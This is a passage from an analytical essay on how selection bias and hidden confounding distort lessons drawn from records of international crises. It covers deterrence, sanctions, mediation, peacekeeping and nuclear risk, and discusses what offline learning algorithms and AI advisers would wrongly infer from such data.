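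Fearon predicts that selection works differently for military strength. A challenger facing a powerful defender can choose what to quarrel about and will tend to avoid issues the defender obviously cares about. Powerful defenders therefore mostly face probes over remote or doubtful interests, and the challengers withdraw when they meet resistance. The data fit this well. When a minor power challenged a major one, the defender's threat succeeded in 18 of 20 cases, compared with 16 of the other 38.

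After 1945, threats by nuclear-armed defenders worked in 12 of 15 cases, while threats by other defenders worked in 2 of 9. A classifier trained on these cases would associate nuclear weapons with successful threats, and its user might mistakenly conclude that nuclear threats make opponents back down. Fearon found at most two cases among the 15 in which a nuclear threat might have persuaded the challenger: Berlin in 1948, and the islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1954–55. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders shared a border with its protégé, compared with five of the nine non-nuclear defenders. This fits his view that challengers took on nuclear powers mainly over distant matters.

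Past crises also offer a false lesson about reputation. Huth had concluded that a defender's threats were less likely to work if it had bullied the same challenger or given in to it in their last crisis. But Huth was comparing these cases with ones in which the two states had no earlier crisis. Threats worked in 16 of the 18 cases without an earlier crisis and in 18 of the 40 with one. (The article misprints two of its counts, but they can be corrected from its overall totals.) When Fearon compared the earlier bargaining styles with one another, he could not rule out that they all had the same effect. The difference came from having had a crisis at all, probably because it showed that both states cared enough about some issue to risk a fight.

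The timing of information also matters. Alliances are visible before a crisis, so they affect who enters it, whereas the defender's behaviour during the crisis comes too late to do so. Threats worked more often when the defender matched the challenger's military moves proportionately or bargained in a "firm-but-flexible" way. Fearon's theory also predicts this, because such behaviour gives the challenger new information. Evidence of the defender's interest can therefore be associated with failed threats if it was public before the crisis and with successful ones if it emerged later. A table that doesn't show when the evidence became public will mix the two effects.

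In *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001), Danilovic assembled a new set of cases from 1895 to 1985 and also found results that fit the expected effects of selection. Alliances predicted behaviour more reliably than researchers had assumed. These results are useful support, though many of the same crises probably appear in both data sets.

### The argument over whether deterrence works

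Selection was also behind a long academic quarrel over rational deterrence theory. According to this theory, a challenger compares the expected losses and gains of attacking and holds back when the losses are greater. In several books from the 1970s and 1980s, scholars examined crises in detail and concluded that the theory had failed. Their case studies often showed leaders ignoring warnings or misjudging their opponents.

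Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, objected that these case-study tests of deterrence broke standard rules of inference and were "so biased as to be useless". Every crisis is already a failure of general deterrence, so a collection of crises cannot show how often deterrence succeeds. A doctor who saw only vaccinated patients who had fallen ill would have the same trouble judging the vaccine. Achen and Snidal objected to using case studies as tests, but still considered them essential for identifying which factors matter and for suggesting patterns that a theory should explain.

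Close study of the crises that happened does not show how many others deterrence prevented, but there are still good reasons to do it. In *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, George and Smoke (1989) defended case studies by pointing out that a theory without measurable definitions cannot predict how any particular crisis will end. They also argued that deterrence can fail through quite different causal processes, which makes the search for one universal rule hopeless. Pooling all crises in one table therefore calls for caution.

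The dispute sharpened when two teams got very different results from much the same history. Huth and Russett found that deterrence succeeded in 34 of 58 cases, or 59 per cent. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, discarded most of these cases, often because they found too little evidence that the challenger seriously intended to attack or the defender to resist. They kept ten, of which at most two were successes. Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, replied that looking only at serious attackers suits a study of how leaders with strong motives misjudge risks, but is the wrong way to choose cases for a general test of deterrence.

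Fearon's argument explains why the stricter rule would produce so many failures. By removing doubtful threats, Lebow and Stein kept the crises in which challengers were hardest to stop. A rational theory of crisis bargaining predicts this result, so it cannot count as evidence against rational behaviour. It does not prove Fearon right either, because serious challengers would also be hard to deter if, as Lebow and Stein believed, leaders under strong pressure to act misread or dismiss warnings.

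Lebow and Stein's demand for evidence of intent also tends to remove successful deterrence from the record, because a challenger that gives up early may never draw up a plan of attack for historians to find in the archives. Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, Britain responded, and Iraq did not invade. Lebow and Stein thought the Iraqi threat was probably a bluff, and they may have been right. But we would also expect to find no serious preparations if British resistance had persuaded Iraq to stop.

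Even when researchers agree that a crisis belongs in the data, they can disagree about how to label its outcome, and a classifier would learn from those labels. George and Smoke scored the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a failure of American deterrence because the Soviet Union imposed the blockade. Huth and Russett scored it as a success because the Soviet Union did not go on to attack. Achen and Snidal noted that the 1958 crisis over Quemoy appears as a success in one study and a failure in another, while a third leaves it out as not acute enough.

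Concessions make crisis outcomes even harder to label. Suppose a defender threatens war and then presses its protégé to hand over some territory, and the challenger accepts. The threat may have prevented an invasion, or at least a larger concession, but it did not protect the status quo. Danilovic added compromise as a third outcome and found that only compromise was strongly associated with the balance of power. Coding every crisis as either a success or a failure would hide that result.

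Coders must also decide who was deterring whom. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a report from HCSS, a strategic studies centre in The Hague, lists getting this wrong among the common errors in assessing deterrence, because one side's defensive measures can look aggressive to the other. American accounts usually treat the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a challenge, but Lebow and Stein point out that Moscow deployed them partly to deter an American invasion of the island. A system trained on the American coding would learn about a challenger that backed down, while one trained on the Soviet coding would learn about a defender whose ally was not invaded.

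### Sanctions, talks and secret deals

Data on economic sanctions have the same problem, because some targets give in to the threat alone. Suppose a government threatens 100 others with sanctions. Forty give in at once, so it imposes sanctions only on the other 60, and 12 of those then give in. A data set that covers only imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 20 per cent (12 of 60), although threats and sanctions together worked in 52 cases out of 100. It would leave out the targets most afraid of sanctions. A finance ministry that judged sanctions by the 20 per cent figure might stop threatening them, and lose the 40 concessions it could have won without imposing any.

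Adding threats to the data helps only if coders also find the threats that failed. A concession makes news, but a private warning that the target ignored and the sender dropped may leave no public trace. If coders find most of the successes and few of these failures, threats will look more effective than they are.

A record that begins with the first meeting is distorted in a different way, because it omits governments that refused to meet. Governments tend to meet when each sees some chance of a deal, so the success rate in such a record will be too optimistic for a leader who wants to push two unwilling governments into talks. The rate can also be too pessimistic where mediators take on the hardest cases.

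When a crisis is settled partly by a secret deal, the crisis appears in the record but some of the bargaining does not, as with the negotiations over missiles in Turkey in 1962. Audience costs, the domestic penalties a leader faces for backing down, help explain such gaps because they give leaders a strong reason to hide concessions.

Suppose leaders stood firm in public in 20 invented crises. In ten of them the leaders also made a secret concession, and nine of those ended peacefully. Only three of the ten without a concession did. Someone reading the public record would conclude that firmness worked in 12 cases out of 20, or 60 per cent, although firmness alone worked in only 30 per cent. A leader who relied on that record would stand firm without making the concession that had brought the higher success rate.

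### Modelling the decision to enter a crisis

Limiting conclusions to the sample studied, as researchers often do when they know it is selective, does not always make those conclusions valid. *Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino, 2002) explains that this depends on how the cases were selected. Researchers who choose cases by an input, for example by studying only crises in Europe, can still get valid results for Europe. But if cases enter the sample because of something connected with the outcome, the estimates can be wrong even for those cases.

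Suppose an outcome is Y = X + ε, where ε is luck and follows a standard normal distribution. Raising X from 0 to 2 raises the average outcome by 2. If only cases with a positive Y enter the record, the record omits the unlucky half of cases at X = 0, and the rest average about 0.80. At X = 2, almost every case enters, and the average is about 2.06. In the record, the same change in X therefore appears to raise the average outcome by only 1.26.

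Signorino's remedy is to estimate the choices that produce the cases together with the outcomes. In his strategic models, each government acts on what it expects the other to do. A challenger attacks if

p × U(war) + (1 − p) × U(defender gives way) > U(status quo)

where *p* is the chance that the defender will fight and *U* is the value the challenger places on each result. The model calculates *p* from the defender's own values for fighting and giving way. Each side also has private reasons that the analyst cannot observe, so the model gives probabilities instead of certainties. A computer then finds the values that make the recorded choices most likely. An analyst with suitable data can add earlier steps, including the choice to start a crisis at all.

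To see how much this matters, Signorino generated artificial disputes from a strategic game and analysed them with simpler methods. Standard selection models allow for hidden factors that affect both decisions but ignore how one side anticipates the other. They generally did worse than strategic models that ignored the hidden factors, except when states knew almost nothing about each other's preferences. Signorino had 2,000 disputes in each simulation and knew which game had produced them, while crisis researchers have far fewer cases and have to guess the game.

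Signorino and Tarar's *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006) applied the method to Huth and Russett's 58 cases. In their game, the attacker decides whether to attack the protégé, and the defender then decides whether to fight. The fitted model correctly classified 96.5 per cent of the attackers' actions (two mistakes) and 93.1 per cent of the outcomes (four mistakes). Always guessing that the attacker would hold back would have been right 59 per cent of the time, and Huth and Russett's earlier models scored 78 and 84 per cent.

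These figures are impressive, but the model was fitted to the same crises it classified. It has 21 estimated coefficients, or one for every 2.8 crises, and Signorino and Tarar dropped variables that were not statistically significant before choosing the final version. As with Schrodt's decision trees, such a close fit may not carry over to new cases. When Signorino and Tarar re-estimated the model without the Soviet–Japanese border crises of 1937 and 1938, and separately without the Berlin blockade, it still classified all three correctly. That is encouraging, but three crises picked as illustrations are a very small test, and they were in the data used to choose the variables.

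More importantly, their game cannot remove the selection that Fearon described, because it starts after the challenger has made a threat and the defender has answered it. Signorino and Tarar acknowledge this and warn that selection may be affecting their results. In a scenario where the two sides' forces are fairly even, their model gives deterrence a 76 per cent chance of success. Adding an alliance between defender and protégé lowers that chance to about zero and makes war almost certain. An adviser who took this result at face value would tell governments never to sign an alliance. Signorino and Tarar suggest instead that challengers who threaten a country with an ally are unusually willing to fight.

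The same difficulty affects their counterfactual for Berlin. When they remove America's nuclear weapons from the model, the probability that the Soviet Union holds back falls from almost one to almost zero, and the United States gives up the city. But the calculation leaves the rest of the crisis unchanged. If the United States had never had the bomb, Stalin might have made different demands, or made them somewhere else, and there might have been no Berlin blockade to model.

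Even a model that fits every recorded crisis cannot settle such questions. Suppose that only 60 of the defenders in the 1,000 invented disputes looked strongly committed and 940 looked weakly committed. The strong group still faces 50 challenges and makes 10 successful threats, while the weak group still faces 300 challenges and makes 180 successful threats. The status quo now survives in 20 of 60 strong cases (33 per cent) and 820 of 940 weak ones (87 per cent). Visible commitment goes with worse results overall, the opposite of the original example. Yet the 350 recorded crises are identical in both versions, so a model fits them equally well in both. Only the disputes that never became crises can show which version is true. If the data omit them, the answer depends on the assumed game.

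Collecting those disputes is expensive and requires difficult judgements. One approach is to include every pair of countries, but most pairs have nothing to fight about. Achen and Snidal show how including them dilutes the results: if an alliance appears to cut the risk of war by 10 per cent across all pairs, and half the pairs were never hostile, the real reduction among the others is 20 per cent. Lebow and Stein proposed following known rivals year by year, through quiet periods as well as crises, and Huth and Russett agreed and had already begun such work. But a year may be quiet because deterrence held or because neither side wanted anything. Telling which requires judging what governments intended when they did nothing, and the two teams had been unable to agree about intentions even in crises where governments had made open threats.

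## Why an action that preceded success may not have caused it

Even a list of every dispute, including those in quiet years, would not record why leaders acted as they did. A president may issue an ultimatum because an intercepted cable suggests that the other side is ready to concede. A mediator may accept an invitation because both governments have privately promised to be reasonable. In both cases, readiness to settle affects the decision to act as well as how the crisis ends. This makes it a confounder, and it stays hidden because no data set records it.

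In 1978, Jimmy Carter mediated talks between Egypt and Israel at Camp David, and the two sides reached an agreement. A *Washington Post* editorial a year later credited Carter with transforming their relations. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, thinks this gives the mediation too much credit. By his count, the two countries had already fought five wars, from which they had learned how damaging further conflict would be. Anwar Sadat had visited Jerusalem in 1977, at some risk to himself, and neither government could safely alienate the United States by letting the talks collapse. Both leaders wanted some prospect of success before they agreed to such public talks.

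Mediation can just as easily get too little credit. In the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002, the United Nations, the European Union, Zambia and two African regional organisations all tried to mediate and failed. South Africa succeeded only after several rounds. But seven states and multiple rebel groups were fighting, so almost any method would have had a poor record there.

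Suppose a data set mixes 100 easy crises with 100 hard ones, and mediators mostly go to the hard ones, where they are needed most.

| | Easy crises | Hard crises | All crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled with a mediator | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Settled without a mediator | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Mediation helps in both kinds of crisis. If mediators went to every crisis, 90 easy ones and 40 hard ones would settle, or 65 per cent of the total, compared with 50 per cent if they went to none. Mediation therefore raises the settlement rate by 15 percentage points, but anyone who sees only the last column will think it lowers the rate by 18.

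If coders had recorded which crises were hard, a researcher could compare crises of similar difficulty and get the right answer. *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (Gilligan and Sergenti, 2008) uses a method of this kind, called matching, to study peacekeeping. But matching can only balance recorded factors, and a crisis may have been hard because hawks had the upper hand in one cabinet, which a mediator could sense but a coder could not.

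### Where mediators really go

The example assumes that mediators go to the hard cases, and Gartner and Bercovitch argue in *Overcoming obstacles to peace* that they do. Mediation itself makes a settlement more likely to last, they argue, but mediated settlements still tend to be short-lived because mediators get the disputes that are hardest to settle for good.

Beardsley found something close to the opposite in the ICB data. Mediation tended to occur when the bargaining problems were manageable enough for success to be likely, or when a government had devious reasons for wanting talks, such as playing for time. Both findings may be true, since mediators could avoid hopeless crises while the easiest ones settle without them. But which crises mediators choose affects how much mediation appears to help. If mediators in the invented example went to 80 easy crises and 20 hard ones, 80 per cent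 of mediated crises would settle, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Mediation would appear to raise the settlement rate by 48 percentage points, although its real effect would still be 15.

Beardsley then examined how far the choice of cases distorts research on what makes mediation work. He counted mediation as effective if the ICB coders had judged it the most important factor in reducing tensions. His simple models included only mediated crises, between 108 and 126 of them depending on the variable. His selection models covered 366 to 436 crises, mediated or not, and jointly estimated whether a crisis got a mediator and whether the mediation was effective. The table gives some of the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A negative coefficient means the factor was associated with less effective mediation. A coefficient passes Beardsley's test of significance if its size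 is at least about 1.65 times its standard error.

| Factor | Mediated crises only | Selection model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in power between the adversaries | −1.72 (2.21) | −4.16 (1.43) |
| Change in that gap | −23.4 (31.5) | −47.1 (18.7) |
| Ethnic component to the conflict | 0.16 (0.25) | 0.38 (0.18) |
| Number of bargaining problems | 0.26 (0.15) | −0.11 (0.10) |
| Number of benefits to third parties | 0.08 (0.16) | 0.30 (0.11) |

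The balance of power seems not to matter in the simple model, but in the selection model mediation is clearly less effective when one side is much stronger. Beardsley's explanation is that a lopsided crisis that still attracted a mediator probably had another advantage that the data omit. Perhaps the stronger side had signalled that it wanted a way out. Among mediated crises, this unrecorded advantage offsets the disadvantage of unequal power.

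The row for bargaining problems is the most alarming if a machine learns from such data. Among mediated crises, mediation was more effective when there were more obstacles to a bargain. This result was statistically significant, but it disappeared in the selection model. A system trained on the mediated cases could have advised a foreign ministry to send envoys wherever the obstacles were greatest.

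But the corrected figures depend on a strong assumption. Beardsley used the same variables to explain both steps, so the data alone could not separate them. He therefore chose an estimator that assumes the hidden influences on the two steps are perfectly correlated, meaning that any unrecorded factor that draws mediators to a crisis helps them to exactly the same degree once they arrive. If Gartner and Bercovitch are right about tough cases, the correlation should be negative.

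The assumption that one hidden factor decides both whether mediation occurs and whether it is effective also affects what the model measures. Under this assumption, mediation occurs when the factor exceeds one threshold and is effective when it exceeds a higher one. The model therefore estimates effectiveness largely by comparing effectively mediated crises with all the others, including those that no mediator entered. Mediators seldom entered lopsided crises, so part of the larger coefficient may reflect how rarely they tried rather than how often they failed. A second data set, SHERFACS, which divides disputes into phases, produced a similar contrast (1.31, not significant, against −1.76, significant), but that analysis used the same estimator and so relies on the same assumption.

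Beardsley's work is good evidence that ignoring the choice of cases can change the conclusions, but weaker evidence for the conclusions he reached instead. He also concluded that mediation helps crises towards a peaceful end once the choice of cases is taken into account. Rohner (2022), reviewing what outside countries can do to foster peace, was more cautious, reporting that a causal effect of mediation had proven hard to establish.

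### What a learning algorithm does with such data

An offline learning algorithm trained on the 200 invented crises, without the column for difficulty, would advise against mediation. More data would only make the wrong answer more precise, as with the airline's ticket sales. With 200 crises, the 95 per cent margin of error around the apparent 18-point harm is about 13 points either way. With 20,000, it is 1.3 points, which puts the true benefit of 15 points even further outside the interval.

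Two situations could produce the same record. In the one shown in the table, mediation helps and mediators go to hard cases. In the other, all crises are equally hard and mediation lowers the settlement rate from 68 to 50 per cent. An algorithm given only data on whether each crisis had a mediator and whether it settled cannot distinguish between them, however many cases it has.

Conservative Q-learning, the standard precaution against untested actions, lowers the estimated value of any action that rarely appears in the data. It does not correct for hidden confounding, which distorts the values of common actions as well as rare ones. In the mediation example, leaders chose mediation in 100 crises and did without it in 100, so both options would receive the same penalty and their ranking would not change.

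Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, tested this precaution on simulated robots in 18 versions of six tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. The demonstrators in the recorded runs had all their sensors, but the learning robot lacked one or more of the readings, which the researchers also removed from the recorded data. The demonstrators therefore acted on information that the learner could not see, much as statesmen act on intelligence that historians never find.

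The researchers used the recorded runs to estimate how promising each situation was, then gave the robot these estimates as hints while it practised. In theory, the hints affect how the robot learns but not which behaviour is best. The table shows average scores relative to a robot that practised without hints.

| Source of the hints | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 1.00 | 1.00 |
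| Conservative Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| T-REX, which infers the demonstrators' goals | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Method that allows for hidden confounders | 1.29 | 1.09 |

On average, hints from the cautious algorithm gave worse results than no hints. When the hopping robot could not sense its thigh angle, it scored 1,450 without hints, 1,096 with the cautious hints and 2,762 with hints that allowed for confounding. With all its sensors, it scored well over 3,000. The results varied widely between training runs, and the cautious hints did help in a few tasks. The median also suggests that the new method's typical advantage was modest. When the robot could not sense its torso angle or any of its joint angles, no method taught it to hop properly.

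After studying the record, these robots practised, so they could discover that a hint was bad. A crisis adviser would not have that opportunity. A government that gets bad advice from a confounded record may learn that the advice was bad only during a real crisis.

### Copying experts who knew more

If the record cannot show which actions worked, a designer might have the system copy the best statesmen instead. The system should then do about as well as they did, even without understanding why, but only if it has the information they used.

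Suppose that in half of all crises the opponent has secretly decided to give way if pressed. An informant tells an experienced leader about this decision, but the data set does not record it. The success rates below are invented.

| | Opponent ready to give way | Opponent not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 90% | 10% |
| Talks | 60% | 50% |

Suppose a leader issues ultimatums to opponents who are ready to give way, offers talks to the rest, and succeeds in 70 per cent of crises. If the record doesn't show which opponents were ready to give way, the crises look alike, and the leader seems to issue ultimatums in about half of them for no reason. An AI system that copies this pattern issues ultimatums at random and succeeds in only 52.5 per cent of crises.

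A system that picks the action with the highest past success rate does even worse. In the record, ultimatums worked 90 per cent of the time and talks 50 per cent, so the system always recommends an ultimatum, which succeeds in 50 per cent of crises. Without the informant, the best policy is always to offer talks, which would succeed in 55 per cent, but neither way of learning from the expert produces this policy.

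The results for T-REX, an algorithm that infers demonstrators' goals from their demonstrations, are a mild example of this failure. Robots performed slightly worse on average with its hints than without them.

A record of earlier events can sometimes make up for the missing information. Shao considers experts who can see some of the hidden factors, and proposes learning a policy based on everything that has happened so far, since earlier moves may reveal what the expert knew. The algorithm outperformed earlier ones in tests that included a simulated ticket market and robot tasks. Juliani and colleagues also tried robots with memory. Memory raised the hopping robot's score from 372 to 3,468 when it lacked four readings of how fast its body and joints were turning, presumably because it could calculate those speeds from successive positions. Yet on the harder walking tasks, robots with memory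 did much worse than those without.

In a crisis, a week of troop movements may reveal a government's resolve in the same way, unless the government is deliberately hiding its intentions, a problem that does not arise when studying a robot's knees.

### Using a stand-in for the missing factor

Another response is to find a *proxy*, a recorded variable that is related to the hidden one. A proxy for the difficulty of a crisis might be how diplomats described the dispute before any mediator arrived. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an offline method using proxies earned 65 per cent more reward under confounding. However, the researchers tested it on problems they had designed, and a designer can make sure that a good proxy exists.

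Adding a proxy for difficulty to the data is not enough. Suppose that diplomats' reports label each of the 200 invented crises as easy or hard and are right 80 per cent of the time. Comparing crises with the same label reduces the apparent harm of mediation from 18 points to about 9. Mediation still appears harmful when it actually helps, because each label covers a mixture of easy and hard crises, and mediators went mainly to the hard ones.

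An analyst who knew the reports' accuracy could recover the truth. Of the 100 mediated crises, the reports label 68 as hard. If *h* is the number that really were hard, then

0.8 × h + 0.2 × (100 − h) = 68

which gives h = 80. The same calculation on the settled crises shows that 32 of these 80 ended in a settlement, or 40 per cent, as in the original table. But the calculation only works if the errors in the reports have nothing to do with mediation or the outcome. If diplomats called a crisis hard because a mediator was on the way, or historians called it easy because it ended well, the answer would be wrong. And if the reports were right only half the time, *h* would drop out of the equation and there would be no answer at all.

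In practice nobody knows how accurate the proxy is, so modern methods combine several proxies. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions for this in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*. One proxy must be related to the hidden factor but not caused by the action. The other proxy, which is the previous situation and the action taken in it, must affect the present outcome only through the present situation, including its hidden parts. Together the proxies must also carry enough information that any change in the hidden factor also changes them, a condition called completeness. The reports that were right half the time do not meet this condition.

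Li and colleagues applied their method to a German survey of families to look for ways to improve long-term relationship satisfaction. They suggest housing and working conditions as possible proxies in such studies. Good proxies are harder to think of for a private assurance between two governments. Such assurances are often meant to stay secret, and officials who keep them secret will also remove the traces that a proxy would need.

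### Looking for something close to chance

An instrumental variable, such as fuel costs in the airline example, affects the outcome only through the action and is unrelated to the hidden factors, so researchers don't need to measure those factors. Such variables are rare in international politics, but *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek 2020) uses one to test whether peacekeepers protect civilians in African civil wars. Because the UN does not choose at random which wars to send peacekeepers to, the paper uses the rotation of African members on the UN Security Council as its instrument.

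The UN Security Council's non-permanent members serve limited terms in seats reserved for particular regions, and its presidency rotates monthly among all members in alphabetical order. Inkstick, a security magazine, explained that membership and the presidency are related to the size of peacekeeping operations, while alphabetical order has no connection with how a war is going. Changes in who sits on the Council can therefore alter peacekeeping for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a war is.

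More invented numbers show how the method works. Take 100 wars with a friendly government on the Council and 100 without. Peacekeepers go to 60 of the first hundred and 40 of the second. Violence against civilians falls in 50 and 44 wars respectively. The estimated effect of sending peacekeepers is

(50 − 44) / (60 − 40) = 0.30

or 30 percentage points. The calculation never compares wars that got peacekeepers with wars that did not, so it does not matter that the UN picked them for hidden reasons.

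The estimate is wrong if a seat on the Council also reduces violence in other ways. Suppose the friendly government also secures sanctions against a militia, and these alone reduce the violence in three of the 100 wars. The real effect of peacekeepers is then (6 − 3) / 20, or 15 percentage points, half the estimate. Because the method divides by the small change in peacekeeping, small violations of its assumptions become large errors. The result also applies only to wars where Council membership led to peacekeepers being sent, assuming that membership never prevented a deployment. It leaves out wars that would have got peacekeepers, or gone without them, regardless of membership. The same limit would apply to a crisis adviser. An instrument that occasionally leads governments to mediate could not be used to estimate the effect of issuing ultimatums in a nuclear crisis.

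### How far off could the record be?

When there is no good proxy or instrument, an analyst can still use *sensitivity bounds* to work out how misleading the record might be. These bounds give the range of effects compatible with the data if hidden confounding is no stronger than a stated limit.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses a common measure of the strength of hidden confounding, written Γ (gamma). Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of an action given the recorded facts are assumed to differ from its odds given the hidden factor as well. A value of 1 means no hidden confounding. In the mediation example, the recorded odds of mediation are 100 to 100, or 1, but the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, for hard crises and 20 to 80, or ¼, for easy ones. Both differ from the recorded odds by a factor of 4, so the true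 Γ is 4.

The same number limits how different the two groups of crises can be. No hidden kind of crisis can be more than Γ times as common among the unmediated crises as among the mediated ones, or less than 1/Γ times as common. Let *r* be the recorded settlement rate with mediation, and *m* the unknown rate at which the unmediated crises would have settled if they had been mediated. Settlements can be at most Γ times as frequent in the unmediated group, so m ≤ Γr. Failures must be at least 1/Γ times as frequent, so m ≤ 1 − (1 − r)/Γ. The same reasoning in reverse gives the lower limits:

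max[ r/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − r) ] ≤ m ≤ min[ Γr, 1 − (1 − r)/Γ ]

With r = 0.5 and Γ = 2, *m* lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Half the crises were mediated, and half of those settled, so mediating every crisis would settle between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of them. The table gives results for other values of Γ and for a policy of never mediating, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

| Assumed limit Γ | Settled if mediators go everywhere | Settled if they go nowhere | Effect of mediation, in points |
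|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 68% | −18 |
| 1.25 | 45–55% | 64–71% | −26 to −9 |
| 2 | 38–63% | 52–76% | −38 to +11 |
| 4 | 31–69% | 43–80% | −49 to +26 |
| No limit | 25–75% | 34–84% | −59 to +41 |

The bounds rank the two policies wrongly when Γ is below about 1.56, and don't rank them at all above that. An analyst who assumed a limit of 1.25 would report a range that looks cautious enough but excludes the true effect of +15. At the correct value of 4, the range includes the true effect but also serious harm, so a government couldn't use it to decide whether to send a mediator.

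Analysts cannot determine the right value of Γ from the data alone. Hess and colleagues note that they can set it using knowledge of the field or rules of thumb based on the data. A value of 1.56 would mean that hidden factors change the odds of mediation by a factor of at most 1.56. A private promise to negotiate could easily change them tenfold, so a small Γ seems very hard to defend for crisis decisions.

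In the bottom row, the range for the effect is 100 points wide, as it always is when the only options are acting and not acting, the outcome is success or failure, and there is no limit on Γ. Such a range always includes zero, so a record alone can never establish which of the two options is better. Juliani and colleagues used the same reasoning to produce the hints that worked best for their robots. For the share of cases in which the demonstrator did something else, their method assumes the best possible result. In the mediation example this would give 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, the upper limit in the bottom row. This optimism helps a robot decide what to try next, but it is dangerous in an adviser whose user cannot try things.

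Hess and colleagues instead choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. In the table, that policy is never mediating, because the lower end of its range is higher for every value of Γ. Never mediating would settle 50 per cent of crises, while mediating in all of them would settle 65 per cent. The method does guarantee a minimum result, but the policy with the highest minimum need not be the best one.

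An extension of the method tests whether a new policy improves on an existing one, which suits governments better. In the example, 118 of 200 crises, or 59 per cent, were settled when mediators made their own choices. With Γ at 2 or more, neither blanket policy is guaranteed to reach that figure, so a cautious system would let the mediators decide. With Γ at 1.25, it would tell all of them to stay at home.

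### Wars that neither side could see coming

Confounding arises because leaders knew things that the record omits. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that whether a crisis ends in war depends mostly on things the leaders did not know either. The error term is the part of a statistical model that covers what its variables do not explain.

Gartzke starts from Fearon's account of why rational states fight. War harms both sides, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer. If each knew how strong and determined the other was, they could agree on terms. They fail to agree because each has private information and a reason to bluff. Gartzke adds that anything a government knows about its opponent will already have influenced its offer. A stronger opponent gets better terms, so its strength doesn't necessarily make war more likely. Crises become wars because of the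 remaining error in each side's estimate of the other, and if leaders are right on average, that error is unpredictable. Researchers may become good at predicting which states will have crises, but Gartzke expects their predictions of which crises become wars to be little better than chance.

Gartzke illustrated this with two states, A and B, that dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost A 20. It would cost B some amount between 0 and *C*, all equally likely, and only B knows the figure. A demands a share *d*, and B fights if accepting would leave it worse off than war. Gartzke calculated that A would demand the most that an average opponent would accept, so war would break out half the time.

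The calculation was wrong, as Gartzke himself acknowledged with a co-author. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, point out that A must also consider what a war would cost A. B fights when its cost is below d − 50, so the chance of war is (d − 50)/C. A therefore chooses *d* to maximise

(d − 50)/C × 30 + [1 − (d − 50)/C] × d

where 30 is what A can expect from a war. The best demand is d = 40 + C/2, and the chance of war is ½ − 10/C. If *C* is 50, that comes to 30 per cent. If *C* is 25, it is 10 per cent, and a forecaster who always predicted peace would be right nine times out of ten.

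The correction weakens the claim that forecasts must be close to a coin toss, but it does not help researchers much, because the chance of war now depends on costs they can hardly measure. Even if the theory is true, they do not know what frequency of war to expect. Another objection is that leaders may not be right on average. If they regularly misjudge opponents in the same way, an outsider could learn the pattern and predict better than they do. Gartzke allows for this by limiting his argument to rational states. He also accepts that researchers may later learn things the participants did not know, which can explain an old war but cannot help an adviser during a new crisis.

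But an adviser does not have to predict individual wars if it can tell how a choice changes the odds. In Gartzke's game, when *C* is 50, lowering the demand from 65 to 52.5 cuts the chance of war from 30 to 5 per cent, even though nobody can say which crises will end in war.

The record would still give the wrong figure for this effect. Suppose A knows from intelligence whether it faces an opponent whose costs could reach 50 or one whose costs stop at 25, and that half of all crises are of each kind. A demands 65 from the first and 52.5 from the second. War follows 30 per cent of the high demands and 10 per cent of the low ones, a difference of 20 points. But making the high demand of the second opponent would raise the chance of war from 10 to 60 per cent. Averaged across both kinds of crisis, the high demand adds 37.5 points to the risk. The record understates this because A used its intelligence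 to make the high demand only of the opponent less likely to fight over it.

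## Too few crises and too many differences between them

Even if historians added every hidden confounder to the crisis record, an analyst would find very few crises that matched on all of these factors and differed only in what leaders did. Nine yes-or-no factors make 2⁹ = 512 combinations, enough to give each of the ICB's 512 crises a different one. Real crises aren't spread evenly across the combinations, but they also differ in far more than nine ways. The analyst could get more matches by leaving factors out, but those factors could then confound the comparisons.

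### What 20 crises without a nuclear strike can show

Take 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, roughly the number that researchers have to work with. None of them ended in nuclear use. If every crisis carried the same risk *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

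p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A record of 20 crises that all ended peacefully is compatible with a risk as high as almost 14 per cent per crisis, or about one in seven. The true risk may be tiny, but 20 cases are too few to show that. The upper limit falls slowly as cases accumulate.

| Crises without nuclear use | Upper limit on the risk per crisis |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
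| 299 | 1.0% |

At a rate of 20 crises in 60 years, it would take about 900 years to reach the last row.

An adviser has to say which policy lowers the risk, which is harder than estimating the risk. Suppose one policy carries a 2 per cent risk of nuclear use per crisis and another carries 1 per cent. The chance of getting through 20 crises without nuclear use is 67 per cent under the first policy and 82 per cent under the second. Such a record is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the safer policy, even though that policy halves the risk in each crisis.

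These figures also assume that the crises are alike in risk. If 19 of them carried no risk and one carried a risk of 90 per cent, a clean record would still occur one time in ten. The average risk would be 4.5 per cent, which doesn't help a leader who needs to know whether the present crisis is like the 19 or the one.

### Plans that nobody has followed

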